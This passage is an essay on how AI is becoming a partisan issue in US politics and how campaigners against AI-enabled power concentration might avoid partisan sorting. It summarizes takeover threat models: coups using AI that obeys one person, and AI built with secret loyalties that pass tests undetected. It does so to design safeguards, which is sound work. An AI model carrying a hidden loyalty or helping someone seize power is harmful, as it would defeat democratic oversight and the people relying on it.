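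Other Republicans have publicly disagreed with Trump. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from his budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment that removed it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have both called for rules on AI companies. A Republican who wants regulation can therefore find well-known members of her party who agree, which in 2015 was much harder for a Republican worried about climate change.

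Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centers in 2026, and Republicans did too. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says that Trump was perhaps the only national politician who still spoke well of data centers. Reason is a libertarian magazine that favors them, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate Trump's isolation.

Most Republicans seem to have resisted Trump's cue on data centers near their homes, perhaps because other Republicans gave the opposite cue, or because people can judge for themselves whether they want a large building nearby and a higher electricity bill. Either explanation would fit earlier research, which found that cues had less effect when people knew more about a policy. Both explanations apply less well to proposals to license AI models or inspect laboratories, which few voters have heard of, so Republicans might follow Trump more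 readily on those.

### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

In the midterm exit poll, the 23 percent of voters who called AI and data centers crucial to their vote favored Democratic House candidates over Republican ones by 66 to 31, which seemed to show AI helping the Democrats.

But that result could occur even if AI didn't change any votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote, 520 for Democrats and 440 for Republicans, which was the split among likely voters in the October Ipsos survey. They all choose for reasons other than AI. If 29 percent of the Democratic voters and 16 percent of the Republican voters then tell an interviewer that AI was crucial, that makes 151 and 70 people. With a few supporters of other candidates, the group calling AI crucial comes to 230 people, who favor Democrats by 66 to 31 percent.

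A voter who disliked Trump had many other reasons to choose a Democrat. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, in which people who thought the economy was bad voted Democratic. Most women, young voters and Latinos said the cost of living was crucial in their vote. Most Republican voters opposed a local data center but still voted Republican, so many people who cared about the subject cared about something else more.

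The exit poll also let people call several issues crucial. When an NBC News poll in October asked for the most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent chose AI data centers. Reason replies that voters who worry about data centers are mainly concerned about electricity prices, so some of them may have chosen the cost of living instead. That is a fair point, but it makes the effect of AI even harder to separate from the effect of prices.

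Campaign advertising gives little clear evidence of how far opinion is sorted by party. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that the subject could not set Democrats apart because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Candidates in close races, who would have won by less anyway, may also have been more likely to mention data centers.

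Local votes give clearer evidence of what people think about data centers themselves. Forty-one measures about them were on local ballots, most proposing bans, pauses or tighter zoning. Opponents of data centers won all but two. These results don't show how people felt about AI in general or which party they trusted with it.

Some groups have since tried to claim the issue for the Democrats. On November 25, the advocacy group Climate Power said a separate exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). The October survey found a Democratic advantage of only 7 points on AI, with half of the public trusting neither party. The two polls covered different subjects and different voters, and people who had just elected Democrats were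 likely to prefer them on many issues. If Democratic leaders believe the 21-point figure, though, they may campaign on data centers more often, which could widen the gap.

### Speeches from a politician without a party

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested how a politician's words affect opinion about AI, which none of these polls can show. They studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some people read a short speech by an invented politician and others read none. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in an optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and lower wages in a pessimistic one, and in a balanced one said that the future was uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers.

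The speeches carried no party labels, so the experiment did not test party cues. "Politicizing" in the paper's subtitle means making AI a political topic, not linking it with one side.

The speeches changed opinions in the expected directions. Among people who read no speech, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each speech mainly affected people who initially disagreed with it. The optimistic speech made pessimists less worried about jobs, and the pessimistic one made optimists more worried.

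Participants could also support an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition, or none. The optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced the share willing to sign any petition by 3 or 4 percentage points. Among those still willing to sign, more chose the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues count this as a fall in polarization, because a smaller share of that group supported the two opposing petitions. They found no significant difference in how people on the left and right responded.

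They conclude that parties had little to gain from making AI a major issue. That was reasonable in late 2024, when party leaders rarely mentioned AI, but by 2026 candidates in both parties were campaigning on data centers. The speeches used in the experiment were about jobs and did not mention electricity bills or data center buildings, so no one could have predicted that campaign from the experiment.

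Battiston and colleagues' result also fits Zaller's model well. Participants could not tell whether a speech conflicted with their party's position, so they listened to arguments they might have rejected if an opposing party had made them. The experiment may show how people discuss AI when party plays no part. That makes it a useful comparison, but we can learn little from it about what happens when Trump gives the optimistic speech and a Democratic senator gives the pessimistic one.

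All three speeches ended by promising the same humane and advanced economy, which may also have softened the disagreement. About 43 percent of people said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy opinions had disappeared. By then Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, which could have overwhelmed the effect of a few paragraphs.

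No published experiment seems to have measured how far supporters of Trump or of either party move after being told where he or their party stands on a specific AI policy. The average effect on other issues, about 8 points, is a reasonable first guess for AI. But Republican leaders disagree about AI, so a cue from Trump alone might move Republicans less than a cue from a united party would. Adding party labels to the speeches by Battiston and colleagues would be a simple way to find out.

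## What does this imply for work on AI-enabled power concentration?

When candidates argued about AI in 2026, they mostly argued about data centers and electricity bills. Neither party seems to have made AI-enabled power concentration its own issue, so the people working on it may still have some influence over whether it divides the public along party lines.

### Who might seize power, and how?

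In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build a hidden loyalty to himself into systems that the military later uses. Or a few insiders could keep exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

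*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, also describes some slower ways for power to become concentrated. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to serve citizens whose work no longer mattered. In the profile's hypothetical scenario, a company called Apex AI supplies security, data and advice to a powerful government council. By 2035 its executives could seize the council, but they don't need to because their AI systems already steer every major decision.

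| Route | Who might take it | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty: government or military AI obeys one official, not the law | A head of state or senior official | Training AI to follow the law, rules for how governments use AI |
| Secret loyalty: AI passes its tests but serves someone's hidden interests | Company leaders, officials or a foreign government | Independent audits, tighter security inside AI companies, whistleblower protection |
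| Exclusive access: insiders keep the best AI for themselves | Company leaders or officials | Access for Congress and auditors, several suppliers for critical systems |
| Wealth: one company or country outgrows everyone who could check it | AI companies or governments | Contracts that limit any one party's influence, data centers in more democracies |
| Control of information: AI advice and persuasion keep people from noticing or resisting | Anyone with much better AI than the public has | Disclosure of what AI can do and how companies use it, AI tools that help people reason |

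80,000 Hours calls several of these routes speculative. AI may not become capable enough, and existing institutions may cope. As of September 2025, the group knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public grant program, worth $4 million.

Some safeguards against one risk can also increase another. Closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. Anyone who proposes a safeguard therefore has to say who should be trusted with it, and Democrats and Republicans rarely trust the same people.

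### A warning implies a culprit

It is hard to warn that someone might use AI to seize a government without making people think of a particular president or billionaire, and most presidents and billionaires are associated with a political party. Warnings about pollution can avoid this problem more easily because they don't have to name a polluter.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to allow any lawful military use of them. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic*. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk when the talks broke down. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass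 surveillance* reports that the Pentagon dismissed the company's limits as "ideological whims", while some Democrats in Congress vowed to contest the decision. The two sides later resumed negotiations.

The safeguards in the table include contract terms that limit what a government can do with AI. Voters who knew nothing about the contract could now learn that a Republican administration opposed such terms and that Democrats defended them.

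The Pentagon's side also had an argument about concentrated power. An elected government answers to voters and courts, so it isn't obvious that a private company should decide which lawful uses the military may make of AI. People worried about concentrated power could side with the Pentagon or with Anthropic, depending on whether they mainly fear company executives or the president.

People who agree that AI companies have too much power can still disagree about the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, says that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of AI. His bill would halt construction of AI infrastructure and give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies (Cervantes, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). A conservative might share his fear of the companies but be more afraid of a government that owned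 half of them. If concern about powerful companies becomes associated with public ownership, some Republicans may come to doubt that the companies' power is a problem, as some came to doubt climate change.

### Three ways the parties could respond

AI-enabled power concentration could become one party's issue, both parties could share the concern but blame different people, or both could support the same rules whoever holds office. The table uses invented figures for the town of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans under a Republican president.

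| Outcome | Worried about AI-enabled power concentration | Would limit the current Republican president's use of AI | Would put the same limits on a future Democratic president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats own the issue | 85 Democrats, 30 Republicans | 85 Democrats, 20 Republicans | 50 Democrats, 50 Republicans |
| Shared worry, different culprits | 80 Democrats, 80 Republicans | 85 Democrats, 25 Republicans | 25 Democrats, 85 Republicans |
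| Same rules for everyone | 80 Democrats, 80 Republicans | 75 Democrats, 75 Republicans | 75 Democrats, 75 Republicans |

A pollster who asked only whether people were worried could not tell the last two outcomes apart, because both would look like bipartisan agreement, with 160 of 200 people concerned. But when the parties blame different culprits, most supporters of whichever party governs oppose limits on their own leader.

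### What people think about companies and government

Groups with a stake in the results paid for many of the polls on this subject. The Little Tech Association, an industry group with about 200 member companies, commissioned the poll in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, paid for the one in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, worked with the pollster Morning Consult on the one in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026).

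Two groups that support stronger AI rules have also published polls. Americans for Responsible Innovation released the survey described in Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*. Guardrails Action and the progressive polling firm Data for Progress surveyed likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio for the poll in Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). On the other side, *Most Americans Think Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* is credited to ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help to fund. Fox News, in *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), and Napolitan News Service (2025) published their own polls.

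| Who commissioned or published the poll | View | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Little Tech Association | Big Tech companies and their CEOs have too much power | 7 in 10 |
| Demand Progress | Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% of Democrats, 74% of Republicans |
| Tech Oversight Project | Big Tech has too much influence over policy in Washington | 61% |
| Napolitan News Service | AI gives more power to the companies that create it than to its users | 59% |
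| Guardrails Action and Data for Progress | AI is a threat to American democracy | About 3 in 5 in each of three states |
| Fox News | Big Tech is a greater threat to the country's future than big government | 52%, with Republicans split |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance | 76% |
| ITIF | Oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 57% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans |

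The sponsors may have chosen questions that suited them, but groups with different aims have all found in their polls that many people distrust the companies. In a CBS News poll, big majorities thought AI companies encourage people to use AI partly to increase the companies' own power. Answers to the Fox News poll have also changed a lot since 2019, when 58 percent of voters were more concerned about big government and 35 percent about big technology companies.

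Who runs the government affects people's views of it more than their views of companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the share of each party with little or no confidence in government and in companies, before and after Trump returned to office.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
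| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

Democrats' distrust of the government rose by 20 points while Republicans' fell by 9, so a campaign for limits on the president is more likely than one for limits on company power to end with each party blaming the other's leader. Encouragingly, very conservative voters still named big government as the greater threat, by 11 points, when a Republican was president. A campaign for limits on company power starts with support in both parties, although a gap has begun to open there too.

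General poll questions about "human control" of AI are of limited use for measuring concern about power concentration. About 8 in 10 Americans, including most people in both parties, think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But an AI army that obeys one general is also under human control, and none of these questions covered which humans should have that control or whether respondents would restrain a leader they had voted for.

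### One safeguard, heard by two parties

Suppose Congress considered a ban on building, selling or using AI systems that secretly serve one person's interests. Few people would openly defend such a system, but the two parties might react differently to the ban depending on how its supporters described it. The reactions below are guesses based on the evidence about culprits and party cues, and nobody seems to have tested them.

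| How a supporter describes the ban | What many Democrats might hear | What many Republicans might hear |
|---|---|---|
| It stops billionaires from programming AI to obey them | A check on Trump's rich allies | An attack on business and on people who back the president |
| It stops a president from building an army that answers only to him | A check on Trump | An accusation against Trump |
| It stops AI companies from hiding their politics inside government systems | An excuse to punish companies that resist Trump | Protection from liberal companies |
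| It makes government AI serve whoever voters elect, within the law | A limit on Trump, though perhaps a weak one | Protection against companies that might sabotage Trump, and a limit on the next Democrat |

Only the last description gives each party something to gain and something to give up. The third may appeal to Republicans because Trump has already signed an order against what he calls "woke AI". But a campaigner who used the third description with Republicans and the first with Democrats would risk building a coalition that disagreed about what the bill should contain.

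The parties would also have to agree on who inspects the AI systems. Most people in both parties lack confidence in the government as a regulator, and an agency under the president's control could overlook a system loyal to him. Several independent auditors could report to the leaders of both parties on a congressional committee, so that neither party could hide a finding. However, 80,000 Hours warns that a secret loyalty might be hard to detect even with rigorous testing.

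The ban on secret loyalties would also not cover AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A president could publicly order the military to train AI systems to obey him without breaking it. Under a Republican president, Republicans might support the ban but resist a rule requiring AI systems to refuse his unlawful orders. Campaigners could then win a unanimous vote for the ban but fail to pass the second rule, which may matter more.

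### Finding allies before leaders commit

People listen to a wider range of messengers before an issue divides the parties, which is a good reason to find allies on both sides early. The most ambitious attempt so far is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced it after workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans. Its supporters include Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and several unions. One of its five themes is avoiding concentration of power, and it opposes decisions about AI's role in society by "unilateral corporate or government decree".

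The seven-country pandemic experiment found that joint proposals from leaders of both parties can remove much of the effect of a leader's name. But the declaration's best-known signers are commentators, campaigners and former officials. Bannon's signature may show Republicans that they can criticize AI companies and still be good conservatives, but it probably influences them less than Trump's opposite message. The signers also blame somewhat different people. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's president warning about "a handful of billionaires", while a conservative supporter accuses both Silicon Valley and the federal government.

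The coalition against the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws may be a better model. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed it, as did state attorneys general and legislators from both parties (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). The proposal would have taken power from their states, so the governors had their own reason to object. That makes them more believable than a politician whose campaign has taken money from the side he supports, as Rick Perry's had in the HPV vaccine dispute.

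This might suggest that the best messengers on power concentration are officials who would lose their own authority, such as governors, judges, military officers and members of Congress. 80,000 Hours similarly says that most powerful people today could lose out to a rival with better AI. But the governors helped to stop a proposal, which is usually easier than passing one.

### Rules for whoever holds office

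Rules that bind any officeholder are the most direct way to keep the two parties from blaming different culprits. Their weakness is that they constrain the party in power first.

Suppose a party leader values a limit on presidential use of AI at 10 units when the other party holds the presidency and at −6 when her own party does. If her party holds the presidency now, an immediate limit is worth −6 to her. If the limit starts after the next election and her party has an even chance of winning, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, so she should support it. If she thinks her party has a 70 percent chance, it is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2, so she should oppose it. If both parties' leaders value the limit this way, they will both accept it only if each thinks her own party's chance of winning is below about 63 percent.

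A rule that took effect in January 2029, after the next presidential election, might therefore attract votes that the same rule would not attract if it took effect now. This inference comes from a simple model and has not been tested. Delay is also risky, because AI may be good enough to help someone seize power before the rule begins. Campaigners could ask for disclosure now and binding limits later, though an administration with something to hide would resist disclosure too.

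### Choosing a policy area, and an audience

Subsystem shopping is promising, but it is easy to choose the wrong policy area. Military policy may be a poor place for secret loyalties, even though the worst cases involve weapons. The widest partisan gap in the survey of state legislators was over autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly a military contract can become a party matter. Protection against spies and sabotage may be a better place, because 80,000 Hours compares secretly loyal AI systems to human spies, and both parties already accept background checks for people with access to secrets. It is not known whether legislators would see the resemblance.

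Leicht (2026) argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that isolated proposals about the most advanced AI tend to fail, and that campaigners should attach them to subjects voters already care about. On child safety, for example, he suggests testing AI systems for their tendency to flatter and deceive people instead of setting age limits. Campaigners on power concentration could ask for the same tests to check whether a chatbot hides whose interests it serves. A test written to protect teenagers would not find a loyalty hidden in a military system, but it could help auditors develop methods for finding one.

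Explaining what a policy contains should weaken the influence of party cues. In the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people weighed arguments for and against several proposals, and majorities of both parties then favored them. PPC, the university program that ran the survey, says majorities also found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that international agencies might abuse their power.

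Few voters will carefully weigh arguments about AI-enabled power concentration on their own. Legislative staff, judges and officials who buy AI systems are the most likely to do so, and they would also write and enforce the safeguards. Detailed explanation is probably better suited to reaching a few hundred of them than millions of voters.

Experts could help, but it isn't clear which ones. When ITIF asked whom people trusted on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22 percent. The military and AI companies had 14 percent each, and a quarter of people weren't sure. Many people who understand secret loyalties well enough to explain them also work for AI companies or take money from people with a stake in AI. Since so few people work on power concentration, one prominent expert who campaigned for a presidential candidate could lead the public to associate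 the whole field with that candidate's party. Constitutional lawyers and retired officers from both parties might be more widely trusted on this subject, although nobody has tested whether they are.

One strategy is to keep attention low, which is how the hepatitis B vaccine stayed out of politics. This suits technical standards, audit methods and contract terms, which companies and agencies can adopt without a public fight. 80,000 Hours also recommends less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". Its reasons go beyond partisanship, because publicity could also give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before their rivals do.

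But quiet arrangements last only while powerful people leave them alone. Vaccine schedules lost their protection when a politician replaced the experts, and a leader trying to take control of AI would have much more reason to interfere. Few voters would object if he removed a safeguard they had never heard of. Quiet work can establish a safeguard, but keeping it will probably require people in both parties who know it exists and would be angry to lose it.

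### Advice from the history of environmentalism

Jeffrey Heninger's *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, published by AI Impacts, is the most detailed guide to how an AI movement can avoid partisanship. His most important recommendation is to build relationships with people and institutions in both parties, including congressional staff and think tanks. He thinks environmentalists made a mistake by not also pursuing rising Republicans while they worked with Al Gore.

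He also tells activists not to give up on one party once a gap opens, because the gap can still grow. He thinks Gore might have reduced the partisan effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* by making it with a prominent Republican such as Arnold Schwarzenegger or John McCain. He warns against proposing badly designed laws and losing, as happened with the 1993 energy tax, because defeat gives opponents a cause to rally around. A movement should avoid taking public positions on unrelated issues that matter to its allies. It should also state its uncertainty honestly and keep facts separate from policy demands, because people who reject the demands may otherwise reject the facts too.

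Heninger acknowledges that he is drawing mainly on one movement, and interested Republicans may have been harder to find in the early 1990s than he suggests. His advice to look for such allies is still sensible, because looking takes little effort and it would be useful to know if there were none. The strongest support for his warning against taking unrelated positions is what happened to the Green New Deal, although that plan combined several causes on purpose.

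His advice to work on local issues, where party lines are weaker, is harder to apply here, because a town can vote on a data center but not on who commands military AI. Cities and states could still set rules for how their own police forces and agencies use AI, which would give officials from both parties some experience with limits on their own power.

Heninger and Leicht seem to disagree about how narrow a campaign should be. Heninger wants a movement to keep to its original purpose, while Leicht expects Congress to pass AI rules only as part of a bargain that gives many groups something they want. A campaign can do both by supporting a mixed bill but speaking publicly only about its own part. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is riskier because it asks supporters to accept 33 principles, including criminal penalties for some executives and a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists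 agree it is safe. A Republican senator who would vote against secret loyalties might refuse to sign because of either one.

### The case for a partisan fight

Avoiding partisanship has drawbacks that its advocates can easily overlook. Parties buy advertising, recruit candidates and give voters a reason to remember an issue, and a small nonpartisan group can't replace them. A Demand Progress poll found broad agreement across the parties about technology companies' influence, but the group used it to urge Democratic leaders to fight Republicans. That may have been a reasonable way to get attention from politicians who were avoiding the subject, such as House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, who had just declined to take a position.

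Careful language can also become too vague to convey the danger. "Power concentration" could mean a company with a large share of the market. If a president began to replace military officers with AI systems that obeyed only him, a group that refused to name him would fail at its main purpose. Campaigners can make such criticism seem less partisan by saying in advance which acts they will condemn and applying the same standard to both parties, though many people would still hear it as partisan.

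Seeking agreement may also weaken the safeguards, as it did with Idaho's law on court software. A rule that covered secret loyalty but not open loyalty would be a similar compromise, and a party that cared strongly about the issue might insist on covering both.

One committed party might also achieve more than two lukewarm ones, as Democrats did with the Inflation Reduction Act. But factories built with that law's help could survive its partial repeal, whereas a ban on loyal AI systems would have no effect once Congress repealed it.

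The better choice depends on when an attempt to seize power is most likely. Suppose a strong partisan law would prevent half of all attempts but last only two years, while a weaker bipartisan law would prevent a fifth and last ten. Suppose also that the chance of an attempt over the next ten years is 10 percent. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each law would remove under these invented figures.

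| | Danger spread evenly over ten years | All the danger in the first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong law that lasts two years | 1 point | 5 points |
| Weaker law that lasts ten years | 2 points | 2 points |

People who expect very capable AI within two years therefore have a serious reason to accept a partisan fight, but they would need a party that can pass the law in time. Until January 2029, Democrats would need many Republican votes to enact a federal law over Trump's veto. They have more freedom in states they govern, and Leicht notes that California and New York have approved laws on the most advanced AI. State laws can require AI companies to disclose information, but they can't control how the president commands the military, so the partisan route offers the least protection against a sitting president from the other party.

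Some gains from a law passed by one party could also survive its repeal. Auditors would keep the methods they had developed, the public would still have the information companies had already disclosed, and companies might continue to train their systems to follow the law. A party acting alone might do best to concentrate on measures with lasting effects like these.

### If AI is already partly sorted

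Some of the advice about acting early comes too late for AI as a whole. Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the same Harris Poll, reported in Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The parties may also have divided quickly in their worry about inequality. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, more than 4 in 10 people in each party expected AI to widen the income gap. Ten months later, the parties were 30 points apart on whether the risk of this was high, though the questions differed.

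Campaigners could respond by keeping power concentration separate from other political disputes about AI. A Republican who likes data centers and thinks AI will make the country richer can still oppose a system that secretly obeys one person, but he is less likely to listen to a warning about such a system if it comes with criticism of data centers. A group that works on power concentration might therefore look for allies among people who are enthusiastic about AI as well as those who fear it.

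Political leaders' silence also becomes less useful once people associate a subject with a party, because people may take their own leaders' silence for disagreement, as on climate change. Public bipartisan support therefore becomes more valuable as the gap between the parties grows, though harder to get. Republican senators and governors who have already criticized AI companies would be natural sponsors. If they won't support a broad law, they may still support a narrow one, such as an audit requirement for AI systems that the military buys.

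There may not be much time. Leicht, writing before the midterms, expected the best opportunity for a federal AI law to come soon after the new Congress took office in January 2027 and to end when presidential candidates began campaigning late that year, because politicians who want to run on an issue have less reason to settle it. He also expected AI to divide each party internally, with Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis challenging Vice President Vance over the administration's record and left-wing Democrats challenging moderates. Those fights would make a law harder to pass, but they might also slow the division between the parties, because voters in each party would keep hearing their own leaders disagree.
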